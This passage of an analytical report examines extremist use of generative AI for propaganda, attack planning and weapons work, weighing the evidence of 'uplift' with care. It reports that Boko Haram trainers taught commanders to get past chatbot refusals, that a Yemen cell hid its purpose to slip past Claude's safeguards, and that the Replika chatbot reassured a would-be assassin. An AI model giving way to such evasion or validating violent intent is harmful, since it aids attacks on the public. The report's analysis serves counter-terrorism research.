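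Later sources suggest that the practice has spread, but give little detail about who is translating what. Blasiak writes that terrorists and violent extremists have used AI to translate manifestos into "various languages". Neves lists translation among the purposes for which jihadists, neo-Nazis and nihilistic extremists are adopting AI. Neither statement specifies the target languages or the quality of the translations.

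Other claims are predictions. GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Artificial Intelligence’* lists a July 2025 article on how AI translation "could" shape the spread of Islamic State propaganda. This is a reasonable expectation, especially for languages in which a group has few volunteers. But AI probably adds little for a short text in a widely spoken language, because free translation software existed long before ChatGPT. It may help more with long audio recordings, which somebody previously had to transcribe by hand.

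A study of AI's effect on extremist translation would need to compare the same outlet before and after it adopted AI. Researchers could record how many languages it published in, how long each translation took to appear, and whether native speakers found the translations convincing. Without such a comparison, a translated manifesto does not show that AI made the translation possible.

### Voices, music and newsreaders

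Extremists could plausibly use cloned voices for propaganda, since a model can imitate a leader from old recordings, but much of the evidence comes from videos in which the voice is only one part. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* reports that the group's online supporters have recreated dead leaders with AI. Graphika found videos in which the likenesses of Russian school attackers sang that they had only handed out presents. It describes other voice tracks that excused or glorified killings, but doesn't establish whether AI cloned any of the voices from a real person.

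The evidence is firmer for music, which far-right movements have long used to build group identity and attract new followers. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) describes how the song generators Suno and Udio made hateful music far easier to produce, and cites Guardian reporting on Suno songs that circulated in summer 2024. In the German study, ISD found 102 AI-made far-right music videos in its sample of 883 posts. It concluded that songs, images and memes helped create a shared identity among members of far-right groups and followers of far-right pages.

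The 102 videos show that music had become a regular part of the German far right's AI output by early 2025. A catchy song could reach more people than a speech, because listeners may share it before they pay attention to the words, but the videos don't establish that this happened.

AI-presented news bulletins are the best-documented attempt to imitate a professional broadcaster. ICSVE, a research centre that studies violent extremism, describes videos in which animated presenters delivered Islamic State news. Some supporters objected that showing recognisable faces was sinful, and the producer obscured the presenters' faces in later releases. Others still wanted the figures removed entirely and suggested the group's flag as a background. Other supporters asked for more bulletins, including some in English and other languages for Muslims in the West. Islamic State in Khorasan Province, the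 group's Afghanistan-centred branch, and its supporters then produced similar bulletins in a different style.

The producer in this dispute could create a presenter cheaply, but had to change the format because part of the intended audience considered it un-Islamic. That objection constrained the producer without any company having to refuse a request, and a count of videos would not reflect it.

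### Tools that researchers and reporters have named

Most of the named tools for images, video and music are consumer products.

| Tool | Reported use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Viggle AI | Videos of attackers dancing | Lucini; ISD; Graphika; GNET |
| PixVerse AI | Dance videos; videos glorifying killers | ISD; Graphika |
| CapCut | Cartoon versions of official propaganda; videos glorifying killers | ISD; Graphika |
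| Alight Motion | Videos glorifying killers | Graphika |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Lifelike videos of mass killers | Graphika |
| Kling AI, Hailuo AI and Veo 3 (Google DeepMind) | Similar videos, as some users began to look beyond Sora | Graphika |
| Grok | Extremist and violent images of a public figure | Graphika |
| Bing's image generator (Microsoft) | Nazi imagery by 4chan users | Axios |
| Suno and Udio | Far-right songs | Lopes |

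The list probably favours tools that are easy to recognise. Viggle's free version leaves a visible watermark on every video, so a researcher can often identify it, whereas many of the images Czerwinsky and Macdonald describe could have come from almost any generator.

Users also switch tools easily. Members of the Edgesphere and the True Crime Community relied heavily on Sora until OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut the service down. Graphika expected the closure to reduce such content only briefly, because some users were already making similar videos with the alternatives in the table.

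### Does the material persuade or recruit?

Violence Prevention Network points out that AI gives extremists professional-looking pictures quickly and cheaply, which can make a handful of people look like a large movement. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argue that because al-Qaeda and Islamic State are highly decentralised, they benefit especially from technology that makes attacks easier to plan and prepare. The same reasoning applies to propaganda, since a supporter with a phone no longer needs a designer or an official media office.

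More propaganda does not necessarily produce more recruits. Islamic State already had plenty of material before generative AI. When its official outlets went quiet as it lost territory in Iraq and Syria, a network of more than 107 unofficial outlets kept publishing, according to ISD. A group that already produces more than its audience can watch gains little from doubling its output. Most people who see a violent video also have no sympathy with the attacker, and may react with disgust or scroll past.

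View counts don't distinguish between these reactions. TikTok recommends videos partly based on what a person has already watched, so many of the 5.4 million views may have come from people who were already interested. But that interest need not have been strong. TikTok began recommending similar videos to ISD's research accounts after they had viewed only five, without liking or following anything, so a curious teenager could presumably start receiving them within minutes.

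AI can also make propaganda less convincing. Armed groups use film of real battles to show that they are fighting and sometimes winning, which synthetic footage cannot show. Arab News' *Daesh supporters turn to AI to bolster online support* quotes an analyst, Borgonovo, who considered an AI-made Islamic State video of unusually high production quality "quite good for an AI product" but only average as propaganda. ("Daesh" is an Arabic name for Islamic State.) Along with the quarrel over animated newsreaders, this suggests that AI is a poor substitute for the official films that once made the group's media famous.

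Authenticity matters less to the people who make and share slop. ISD argues that they value "memetic resonance", meaning that other users recognise the joke, enjoy it and pass it on. The video of the Sri Lankan bomber at a football match with the Christchurch attacker appeals to its audience because it presents two mass murderers as celebrities, and an obviously fake scene can do that as well as a realistic one.

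Comments show that some viewers respond to the videos. Lucini found TikTok commenters asking for more information about an attack, and others requesting a video of a particular murderer. Members of the True Crime Community told one another that the lifelike videos made them feel closer to killers and made the killers seem "real". Graphika adds that some members are minors who were small children, or not yet born, when the attacks happened. These comments show curiosity and attachment, which could be early steps towards violence. However, they come from the few viewers who wrote something, and most of them probably went no further.

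A United Nations monitoring team quoted by ISD found "some evidence" that ideology matters less in recruiting younger people, and that the appeal of violence can draw them in. If that is right, the dance videos could help to recruit people even though they contain almost no ideology. But the finding concerns young recruits in general and doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

A fair test would compare similar propaganda made with and without AI and follow what viewers did afterwards. ISD and Graphika did neither, and such an experiment would be hard to justify if it meant showing teenagers murder fan videos. Researchers could more safely compare how widely AI-made and ordinary posts from the same accounts spread, though this would not show whether the posts recruited anyone.

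The claim that AI propaganda is producing attackers therefore remains unproven. The True Crime Community is a particular reason for caution, because ISD linked it to four school shootings in 2024, at least a year before Graphika documented the lifelike videos. The community had members willing to kill before those videos existed, though AI may deepen the fascination with killers or bring it to more young people.

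## How have individual attackers used chatbots to plan violence?

People planning violence have asked chatbots about explosives, used them to help write a manifesto, and confided in them as companions. Public evidence usually shows what a person asked, but much less often whether the answers mattered. The earliest and clearest example of a chatbot's words changing what an attacker did is from 2021, when a man who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill the Queen gave himself up after remembering something a chatbot had told him.

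### About a dozen plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026, ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, published an analysis of twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. Its researchers looked for operational use, meaning use that helps someone prepare an attack, and not for cases where people used AI only to make or spread propaganda. They concentrated on Europe and North America.

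ICCT also reports "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in those two regions since the beginning of 2025. Its introduction gives both figures without reconciling them. They are compatible, because eleven is a minimum, but "about a dozen" is safer than either figure.

A dozen plots is a small number compared with all terrorism. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual report on terrorism, records 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 alone and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences. The comparison is rough, since ICCT counted plots over a longer period and a wider area. ICCT's figure may also be too low. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) points out that it is often hard to know exactly how a suspect used AI because security agencies don't release the information.

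In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) used their own database of that year's plots and attacks. They found people using AI to learn about subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding detection, to generate images of the attack they were planning, and to refine their tactics through conversation. In a case outside organised extremism, DW reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette.

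The six cases below are among those researchers and reporters mention most often, but the amount of public detail varies greatly. Chail's case predates ICCT's count, which covers cases since 2025, while the other five fall within its period and regions.

| Case | Tool | Reported use | Basis for the claim | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, December 2021 | Replika | Companionship and reassurance | Messages that a court examined | Political revenge, mixed with delusion |
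| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Research | Police review of the attacker's requests | Political grievance |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Not specified | Researchers' list, citing a news report | Not specified |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | An AI chat program | Not specified | Researchers' list, citing a news report about the FBI | Not specified |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Research and help with a manifesto | Court records for the research; a news outlet for the manifesto | Unclear |
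| Montreal, August 2026 | Not named | "Potential planning" | Police allegation | Extremist, according to police |

### Jaswant Singh Chail and his AI companion

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in a private part of the Windsor Castle grounds. Chail was wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842, and received a nine-year sentence.

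Earlier that month, Chail had joined Replika, an app that lets users create and talk to an artificial companion. He called his companion Sarai. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it before his arrest, or over 200 a day.

In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he began talking to the chatbot. Chail had applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so neither the idea nor the weapon came from the chatbot.

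The chatbot did reassure Chail. On 5 December, he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. He later asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December, he asked for advice about going after his target earlier than planned, and it said that would be all right. But its answers were inconsistent. When Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, it said it would never let him die, yet agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

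Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Two of them commented on the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to it. Chail had told Brown that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor". Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic but accepted that the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Both experts took the chatbot's possible influence seriously despite their very different views of his mental state, which makes it more credible, but neither could say how much difference the encouragement made.

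The evidence that the chatbot helped to stop Chail is stronger. He told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, decided that he was not a killer, and walked out to surrender. He denied that he gave up because the plan was failing. Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan after remembering the chatbot's words, although a suspect has an obvious interest in giving such an account.

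A search engine could hardly have had either effect. Chail used the web for practical matters, such as finding the Queen's route at Windsor. The chatbot may have influenced one practical matter, his choice of where to go. He wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle, but this is weak evidence, and Hilliard noted that Chail may have rewritten parts of the journal to suit a particular story.

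Chail's motive is also hard to classify. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians, and had wider ideas about destroying old empires. He also identified as a Sith, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and wrote that he was an assassin and "not a terrorist". Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence, but that the idea of killing the Queen did not come from mental illness. It seems reasonable to count the case as ideological, though illness shaped how he carried out the offence.

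Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that chatbots might radicalise people. GNET set out to test the evidence for this because the warning could influence policy. Chail's case offers only limited support, because the chatbot reassured someone who had already chosen a victim rather than leading a peaceful person towards violence.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion. FOX 13 Seattle's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, citing the Associated Press, reports that seven people had minor injuries and that the hotel was undamaged.

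Six days after the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, police said they had "clear evidence" that the suspect had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). He had asked about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he asked how to buy a phone without identifying himself. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that he asked his questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion.

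These were research questions. None of the published ones asked ChatGPT to choose a target, justify the attack or strengthen his resolve.

The police and OpenAI differed widely on how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, called the use of AI a "game-changer". He told reporters it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device (MPR News, 2025). In a statement published by Scripps News, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Tom's Hardware, however, described some of the answers as crucial to the planning.

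All of these accounts could be true. An attacker can depend on a fact that is also easy to find elsewhere, and a new way of looking something up doesn't necessarily lead to a more dangerous device. In his remarks, the sheriff did not identify an answer that Livelsberger used and would have struggled to find another way.

Livelsberger's background makes it less likely that ChatGPT added much to his abilities. He was a special forces soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he presumably knew more about weapons and planning than most people who might ask a chatbot about them. The most likely benefit is that ChatGPT saved him time. This judgement is provisional because police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch when they announced their findings (Fortune, 2025).

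In his notes, he called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the nation's troubles, and officials concluded from his writings that he had not meant to kill anyone else. The message was political, but a political grievance is not necessarily an ideology, so the case falls near the edge of extremist use. Many articles about terrorists and AI include it without this caveat.

### The Montreal arrest

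The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) has made a more serious allegation, with far less public detail, against the teenager it arrested in Montreal on 21 August 2026. The RCMP's *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026) alleges that he used AI "in the potential planning" of a school attack and posted threats against various groups on Telegram.

The RCMP doesn't name the AI tool or describe anything the suspect asked it. "Potential planning" could mean detailed questions about a particular building or a single search about an earlier attack. The RCMP also doesn't explain how he came to the authorities' attention, beyond crediting intelligence that the FBI had shared a few weeks earlier. That intelligence might have come from an AI company, the Telegram messages or another source.

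The police asked for a peace bond, a court order that places conditions on a person without convicting them of a crime. They said they had reasonable grounds to fear he might commit crimes related to violent extremism, a much lower standard than proof that he planned one. CTV News reported at the time that no charges had been laid, and the RCMP said charges might come later.

The RCMP treats the case as ideologically motivated violent extremism, though it doesn't specify the ideology. If a court later hears the evidence, the case could become one of the more informative. For now, it shows that police believe AI played some part. It cannot show whether AI made an attack more likely, particularly since police intervened before one took place.

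### Attacks with an unclear motive

In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. DW reports in a photo caption that the attacker wrote a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT. Finnish court records also describe the attacker's research on stabbing attacks.

DW doesn't say whether "with the aid of" means that ChatGPT corrected the spelling, translated a few paragraphs or supplied most of the argument. Supplying the reasons for an attack might have helped a hesitant teenager to feel justified, whereas tidying the text is little more than a word processor does.

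An attacker doesn't need a manifesto to stab people. It may matter more afterwards, if other people read it and want to imitate the attack. The research could have affected the attack more directly, but a stabbing takes little technical knowledge, and a search engine could have found accounts of earlier stabbings. So there is no good public evidence that ChatGPT made the Pirkkala attack possible or more harmful. DW's report doesn't describe the manifesto's contents, so it can't settle Wells's doubt about whether the attack was terrorism.

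There is less evidence about two American attacks. Czerwinsky and Macdonald name the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and the May 2025 bombing in Palm Springs, California, as attacks with "documented" use of AI. They cite a Guardian report about the shooting and ChatGPT, and a CNBC report about the FBI's investigation of the bombing and an AI chat program.

Their article mentions these attacks in passing, as proof that extremists use AI, and does not say what either attacker asked. It is reasonable to cite the two cases as examples of reported use, but not of uplift. "Documented use" could mean that an attacker sought technical instructions, legal advice or somebody to talk to. An attack's inclusion in an article on violent extremism also does not establish that its motive was ideological.

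The same list includes Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian school shooting with no clear ideology, but its link leads to an NBC News report about a different case, in which officials accused a man of building bombs to detonate in Manhattan. The error doesn't undermine the general point, but it shows why anyone compiling a count should check each case against police or court records instead of copying a list from another publication.

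### Research, targets, manifestos and encouragement

Research is the use with the strongest evidence, because investigators can easily recognise specific questions on a seized device. Livelsberger's questions are the clearest example. Research is also, in principle, the easiest use to compare with a web search. An investigator could check whether the person had already looked up the same information, whether an ordinary search would have found it quickly, and whether the plan changed after the chatbot answered.

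The evidence that attackers used chatbots to choose targets is much weaker. Apart from the line in Chail's journal, none of the public details in these six cases shows a chatbot proposing a place or a victim. Attackers may still have asked, since police often withhold such details and the Montreal allegation is broad enough to include a question about where to attack.

An investigator who has only the finished manifesto may not know whether its ideas came from the attacker or the chatbot. If the full conversation survives, the order of the messages can help. A person who pastes in a complete draft and asks for better grammar has made up his mind on his own, but if he began with a vague complaint and ended with a list of enemies, the chatbot may have done something closer to encouraging him.

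Encouragement is the use that differs most from a web search and is the hardest to measure. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings and forensic reports increasingly contain conversations in which suspects asked chatbots to validate their ideology or justify an attack, as well as to explain how to make bombs. DW, which quotes the testimony, doesn't say how many suspects did so. A request for approval shows only that the person wanted it, since the chatbot might have refused, argued back or, as with Chail, done different things on different days.

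### Did the chatbots do more than a web search?

Experts broadly agree that would-be attackers can find most of the information they want without AI. They disagree about how much that matters.

Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, concedes to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information. He argues that AI changes how quickly, easily and fully people can find it, so people who lacked time or ability can get further. He worries more about conversation, and contrasts finding a bomb-making manual with having "a bomb-making coach". Unlike a manual, a coach can answer follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings.

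This is a good reason to expect uplift, particularly for beginners attempting something technically hard. But the cases here are a poor test of it, because Livelsberger was not a beginner, the Pirkkala attacker used a simple method, and Chail already had his weapon. Europol found that most terrorist attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small groups using relatively simple methods. Coaching would add little to many such attacks, though it could matter if it enabled some of those people to attempt more complicated ones.

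Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, compares chatbots with "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers over social media to encourage them to carry out attacks. Dass thinks lone attackers have to some extent turned to AI for that support, although he does not believe it has replaced human planners. The comparison is useful because it covers emotional as well as practical support. However, virtual planners wanted attacks to happen and looked for recruits, whereas Chail supplied the plan himself and the chatbot sometimes discouraged him.

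Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, suggests that AI can shorten the path to violence by validating a person's grievances before they begin to plan. She says there "isn't necessarily evidence" that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. Chail's messages fit the idea that a chatbot can reinforce a belief someone already holds, but he was severely ill, and his single case is a poor guide to how most users would respond.

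Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, because success depends on many things besides information. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall. Wells's prediction is similar, and a rise in ICCT's count would be hard to interpret under either one.

Researchers can learn more from the dates in individual cases. Hilliard could say that Chail had formed his plan before he joined Replika because the court knew when he had applied for jobs, bought the crossbow and created his account. Comparable dates for Las Vegas or Pirkkala would show whether the attacker chose the method before or after consulting ChatGPT. They would not show what he would have done without it, but they could rule out some of the stronger claims about ChatGPT's role. GNET observes that AI's specific impact in individual cases is difficult to determine. For most of these attacks,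 no basic chronology is public yet.

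## What have armed groups gained from AI, and how strong is the evidence?

An armed group can pay for several chatbots, train people to use them, and keep the know-how when one of them dies or defects. A lone attacker can do little of this. Until 2026, most public evidence about armed groups' use of AI came from the propaganda they posted online, which reveals very little about what happens in their camps. Two disclosures that year went further. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, published a study of Boko Haram based on interviews with former members, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a weapons-development cell in Yemen that it had found among its users.

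### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram emerged in north-eastern Nigeria in the early 2000s. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), aligned with Islamic State, and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS).

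Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, appeared on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. With about two interviews per person, she could go back over earlier answers, but the evidence still comes from only 27 people. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, Juelich says she still needed to build a lot of trust to find them, even after working on the case for almost a decade.

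The interviewees named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use the tools. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* includes an account of a session in which trainers gathered "the top people in a room" and demonstrated a chatbot with a projector.

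Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the trainers also brought laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. They helped set up accounts, taught commanders how to word requests and get past refusals, and answered questions afterwards. Islamic State operatives gave some of ISWAP's training online. JAS members said their faction received similar training from different jihadist contacts.

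Both factions then created dedicated AI units, which ASIS International says had five to 20 members each. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, which reposts an article from The New Humanitarian, describes the staff as trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, so much of this use ran on hosted services.

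Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) adds that leaders restricted access to keep oversight.

Interviewees said the factions used AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, they used it to plan, identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and refine explosive devices. During an attack, they asked it for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. One former member said they consulted AI "anytime they did not have a clear understanding of something". The chatbots refused some requests, but interviewees described the refusals as manageable.

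Earlier research described much less organised use of AI. A previous GNET article called AI use by terrorist groups in Africa "emerging, with little sophistication", whereas Juelich says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that the groups have "really institutionalised it".

### What the factions say they gained

The most plausible of the claimed gains is help with unfamiliar or faulty weapons. A group that captures military equipment usually gets no instructor and may have no manual, so even a basic explanation from a chatbot could be useful. The chatbot may be wrong, but people who handle weapons every day can check some of its answers. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

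The claim about explosives is harder to assess. A former member recalled that the group's bombs became more powerful after it got advice from AI on their composition. He may be right, but his account relies on his memory of how large the explosions looked rather than on measurements. The factions also had experienced bomb-makers, who might have improved the designs without AI.

The foreign trainers who taught commanders to use chatbots may also have passed on other useful knowledge. Juelich suggests that knowledge of AI is moving through the same networks that have long carried weapons skills, drone expertise and battlefield tactics. An interviewee who saw bombs improve after the trainers' visits could therefore credit the chatbot for something a trainer had explained.

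The claim about tactics has a similar problem. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. But a commander might have learned the same thing from losing 60 fighters, without AI.

Researchers could test this claim with records of attacks. If both factions turned to smaller raids soon after they set up their AI units, and similar groups without such units did not, the interviewee's explanation would be more plausible. Researchers would still need to account for changes in the Nigerian army's defences and in the factions' size.

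Following a chatbot's advice can also get a group's own fighters killed. ISWAP fighters used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film, hoping to cross the trenches around fortified bases. The Decoder reports that eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, but it does not say whether those eight went on to use the technique in a raid.

Some former members also said they had used AI to improve armed drones. ASIS International quotes the study as saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites, that no single improvement would have made possible. This comes close to claiming that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible, but HSToday reports that the study does not make that claim and does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities.

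The two accounts are compatible. A complicated operation may need better planning, equipment and communications at the same time, and a group might be able to get each of these without AI. The interviews do not show what the factions would have achieved with web searches, printed manuals and the same foreign trainers.

The study is therefore good evidence of use but weaker evidence of uplift. ASIS International calls the reported gains uplift, but it defines uplift as any improvement in capability that doesn't need significantly more resources, which would include a better radio. If uplift means help beyond what someone could easily get without the model, nobody has shown how much of it Boko Haram received.

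Small Wars Journal also overstates the evidence when it concludes from Juelich's study and an article on individual plots that AI is "automating" planning and decision-making in terrorist groups. Juelich's interviewees say that a specialist asks AI a question, and a commander hears the answer and decides what to do.

### How reliable are the interviews?

The study has the usual weaknesses of interviews with former members. The people best able to describe the AI units belonged to a small, trusted group and may have been the most enthusiastic about the technology.

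The central finding is more convincing because former members of both ISWAP and JAS described dedicated units with controlled access, even though the two factions are rivals and received training from different outsiders. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews support his research.

Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Juelich says she held them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and her account is more reliable.

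The AI use described in the study dates mainly from 2024, according to ASIS International. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved that year. Some of them described training sessions as late as 2025, so a few presumably left later or heard about those sessions from others.

Since 2024, developers have added safeguards to chatbots, so a group might now find it harder to get the same answers. The models are also far more capable, so any answers it did get could be more useful. The interviews therefore cannot show how much help Boko Haram could get from AI at the end of 2026, and they could overstate or understate it.

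The study also covers only one movement. It argues that Islamic State has "likely" given similar training to other affiliates, because the group spreads technical skills across its branches. This inference is reasonable, but former members of Boko Haram are poor sources on what happened in Afghanistan or Somalia.

Some interviewees said Boko Haram had considered weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Juelich treats this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, but states that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". The interviews provide evidence of interest in such weapons, but not of an ability to make them.

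### The weapons cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic has a different kind of evidence because it could see what users typed. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

In the case Anthropic labels GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile, and a family of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The cell's stated goal for the ballistic missile was a range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

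Anthropic reports that the cell used Claude Code, its tool for writing software, in place of human software engineers. The work included flight simulation and software to guide and stabilise a vehicle in flight. The users ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through, partly because the users hid what the software was for.

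Other parts of the account are inferences. Anthropic states that the cell test-fired a guided rocket, but says only that the test "appears" to have failed. It infers this because the users returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. They would be unlikely to do that after a successful test, so the inference is sound, though they might have asked the same questions if the rocket had flown well but missed its target.

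Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service, but says its view of the programme was limited. The 2,000-kilometre figure is therefore a goal. The missile might have been close to construction or might have existed only in documents and code.

Anthropic also does not name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthi movement is an obvious candidate because it controls most of northern Yemen and has an established missile programme, but location alone does not prove a connection. If the cell worked for the Houthis, the case would resemble a government's weapons programme more than a typical terrorist plot, because the movement governs territory and runs its own armed forces. Counts of extremist use should list the case separately until somebody identifies the group.

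According to Anthropic's disclosure, Claude did work for the cell that would otherwise have required programmers, who may be scarce in northern Yemen. Anthropic also says that the users in this and three similar cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude probably saved a capable team time and labour, but the only known test went badly.

That balance could change, as Anthropic found consistent progress when it tested its models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. Anthropic notes that improving weapons or the process of finding targets has typically required expert human labour. A simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of building and launching a real rocket, but software is a substantial part of the work, and AI models are already very good at writing it.

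Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell and shared information with governments and other companies. The cell had already built a simulation toolkit that could run offline without Claude, so the ban could not undo everything the cell had gained.

Anthropic describes the cases in its report as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse, so they are not evidence of how many similar cells exist. The Yemen case still complements the Boko Haram study. Anthropic could read the requests but could not watch the launch, while Juelich's interviewees took part in the fighting but had to remember what the chatbots had told them. Nobody has yet published both kinds of evidence about the same group.

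### How Islamic State and al-Qaeda regard AI

Islamic State's branches and supporters have promoted AI more openly than al-Qaeda's. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) notes that *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of Islamic State's Afghanistan-centred branch, has encouraged readers to use AI tools. The same branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Islamic State's training of ISWAP began around the same time, so its interest was not limited to propaganda.

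There is less evidence of al-Qaeda using AI. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, cites a report that at least one al-Qaeda affiliate has offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits. Wells found that pro-al-Qaeda accounts had discussed or promoted generative AI, but found only isolated examples of al-Qaeda using it. He suggests that groups like al-Qaeda have tended to put long-term survival ahead of short-term innovation.

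A local cell may use a chatbot even when its leaders are cautious, as the Delhi bombing showed. But the main accused reportedly learned about explosive devices from YouTube as well as ChatGPT, according to the Indian charge sheet that CSIS cites.

The contrast between the two organisations may partly reflect how much each one publishes. Islamic State has a large network of unofficial outlets, so researchers have more chances to find its supporters discussing AI. Most of the evidence comes from branches, affiliates and supporters, so it is a poor guide to what either organisation's central leaders think.

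Religious objections could slow adoption in both. Glazzard and his co-authors discuss earlier researchers' concerns that a group relying on AI could lose legitimacy with its supporters and that its material could seem inauthentic. They argue that these risks are especially high for jihadists, who value established sources of religious authority and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can represent the divine.

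This argument is persuasive for sermons and religious rulings, and it fits the complaints about Islamic State's animated newsreaders. It is much less persuasive for a question about a broken rifle. People often translate Boko Haram's name as "Western education is forbidden", yet a former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." He apparently saw no conflict between his faith and a chatbot built in California, perhaps because he was asking for practical advice rather than religious guidance.

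### The case that AI has changed little

Glazzard and his co-authors published their article in May 2026, two months before the Boko Haram study. They condense two existing lists of features that make a technology attractive to terrorists into three tests. Capability is what the technology can do and what users believe it can do. Availability is how easily they can get and use it. Effect is what it achieves, physically and in the minds of the people it is meant to frighten or persuade.

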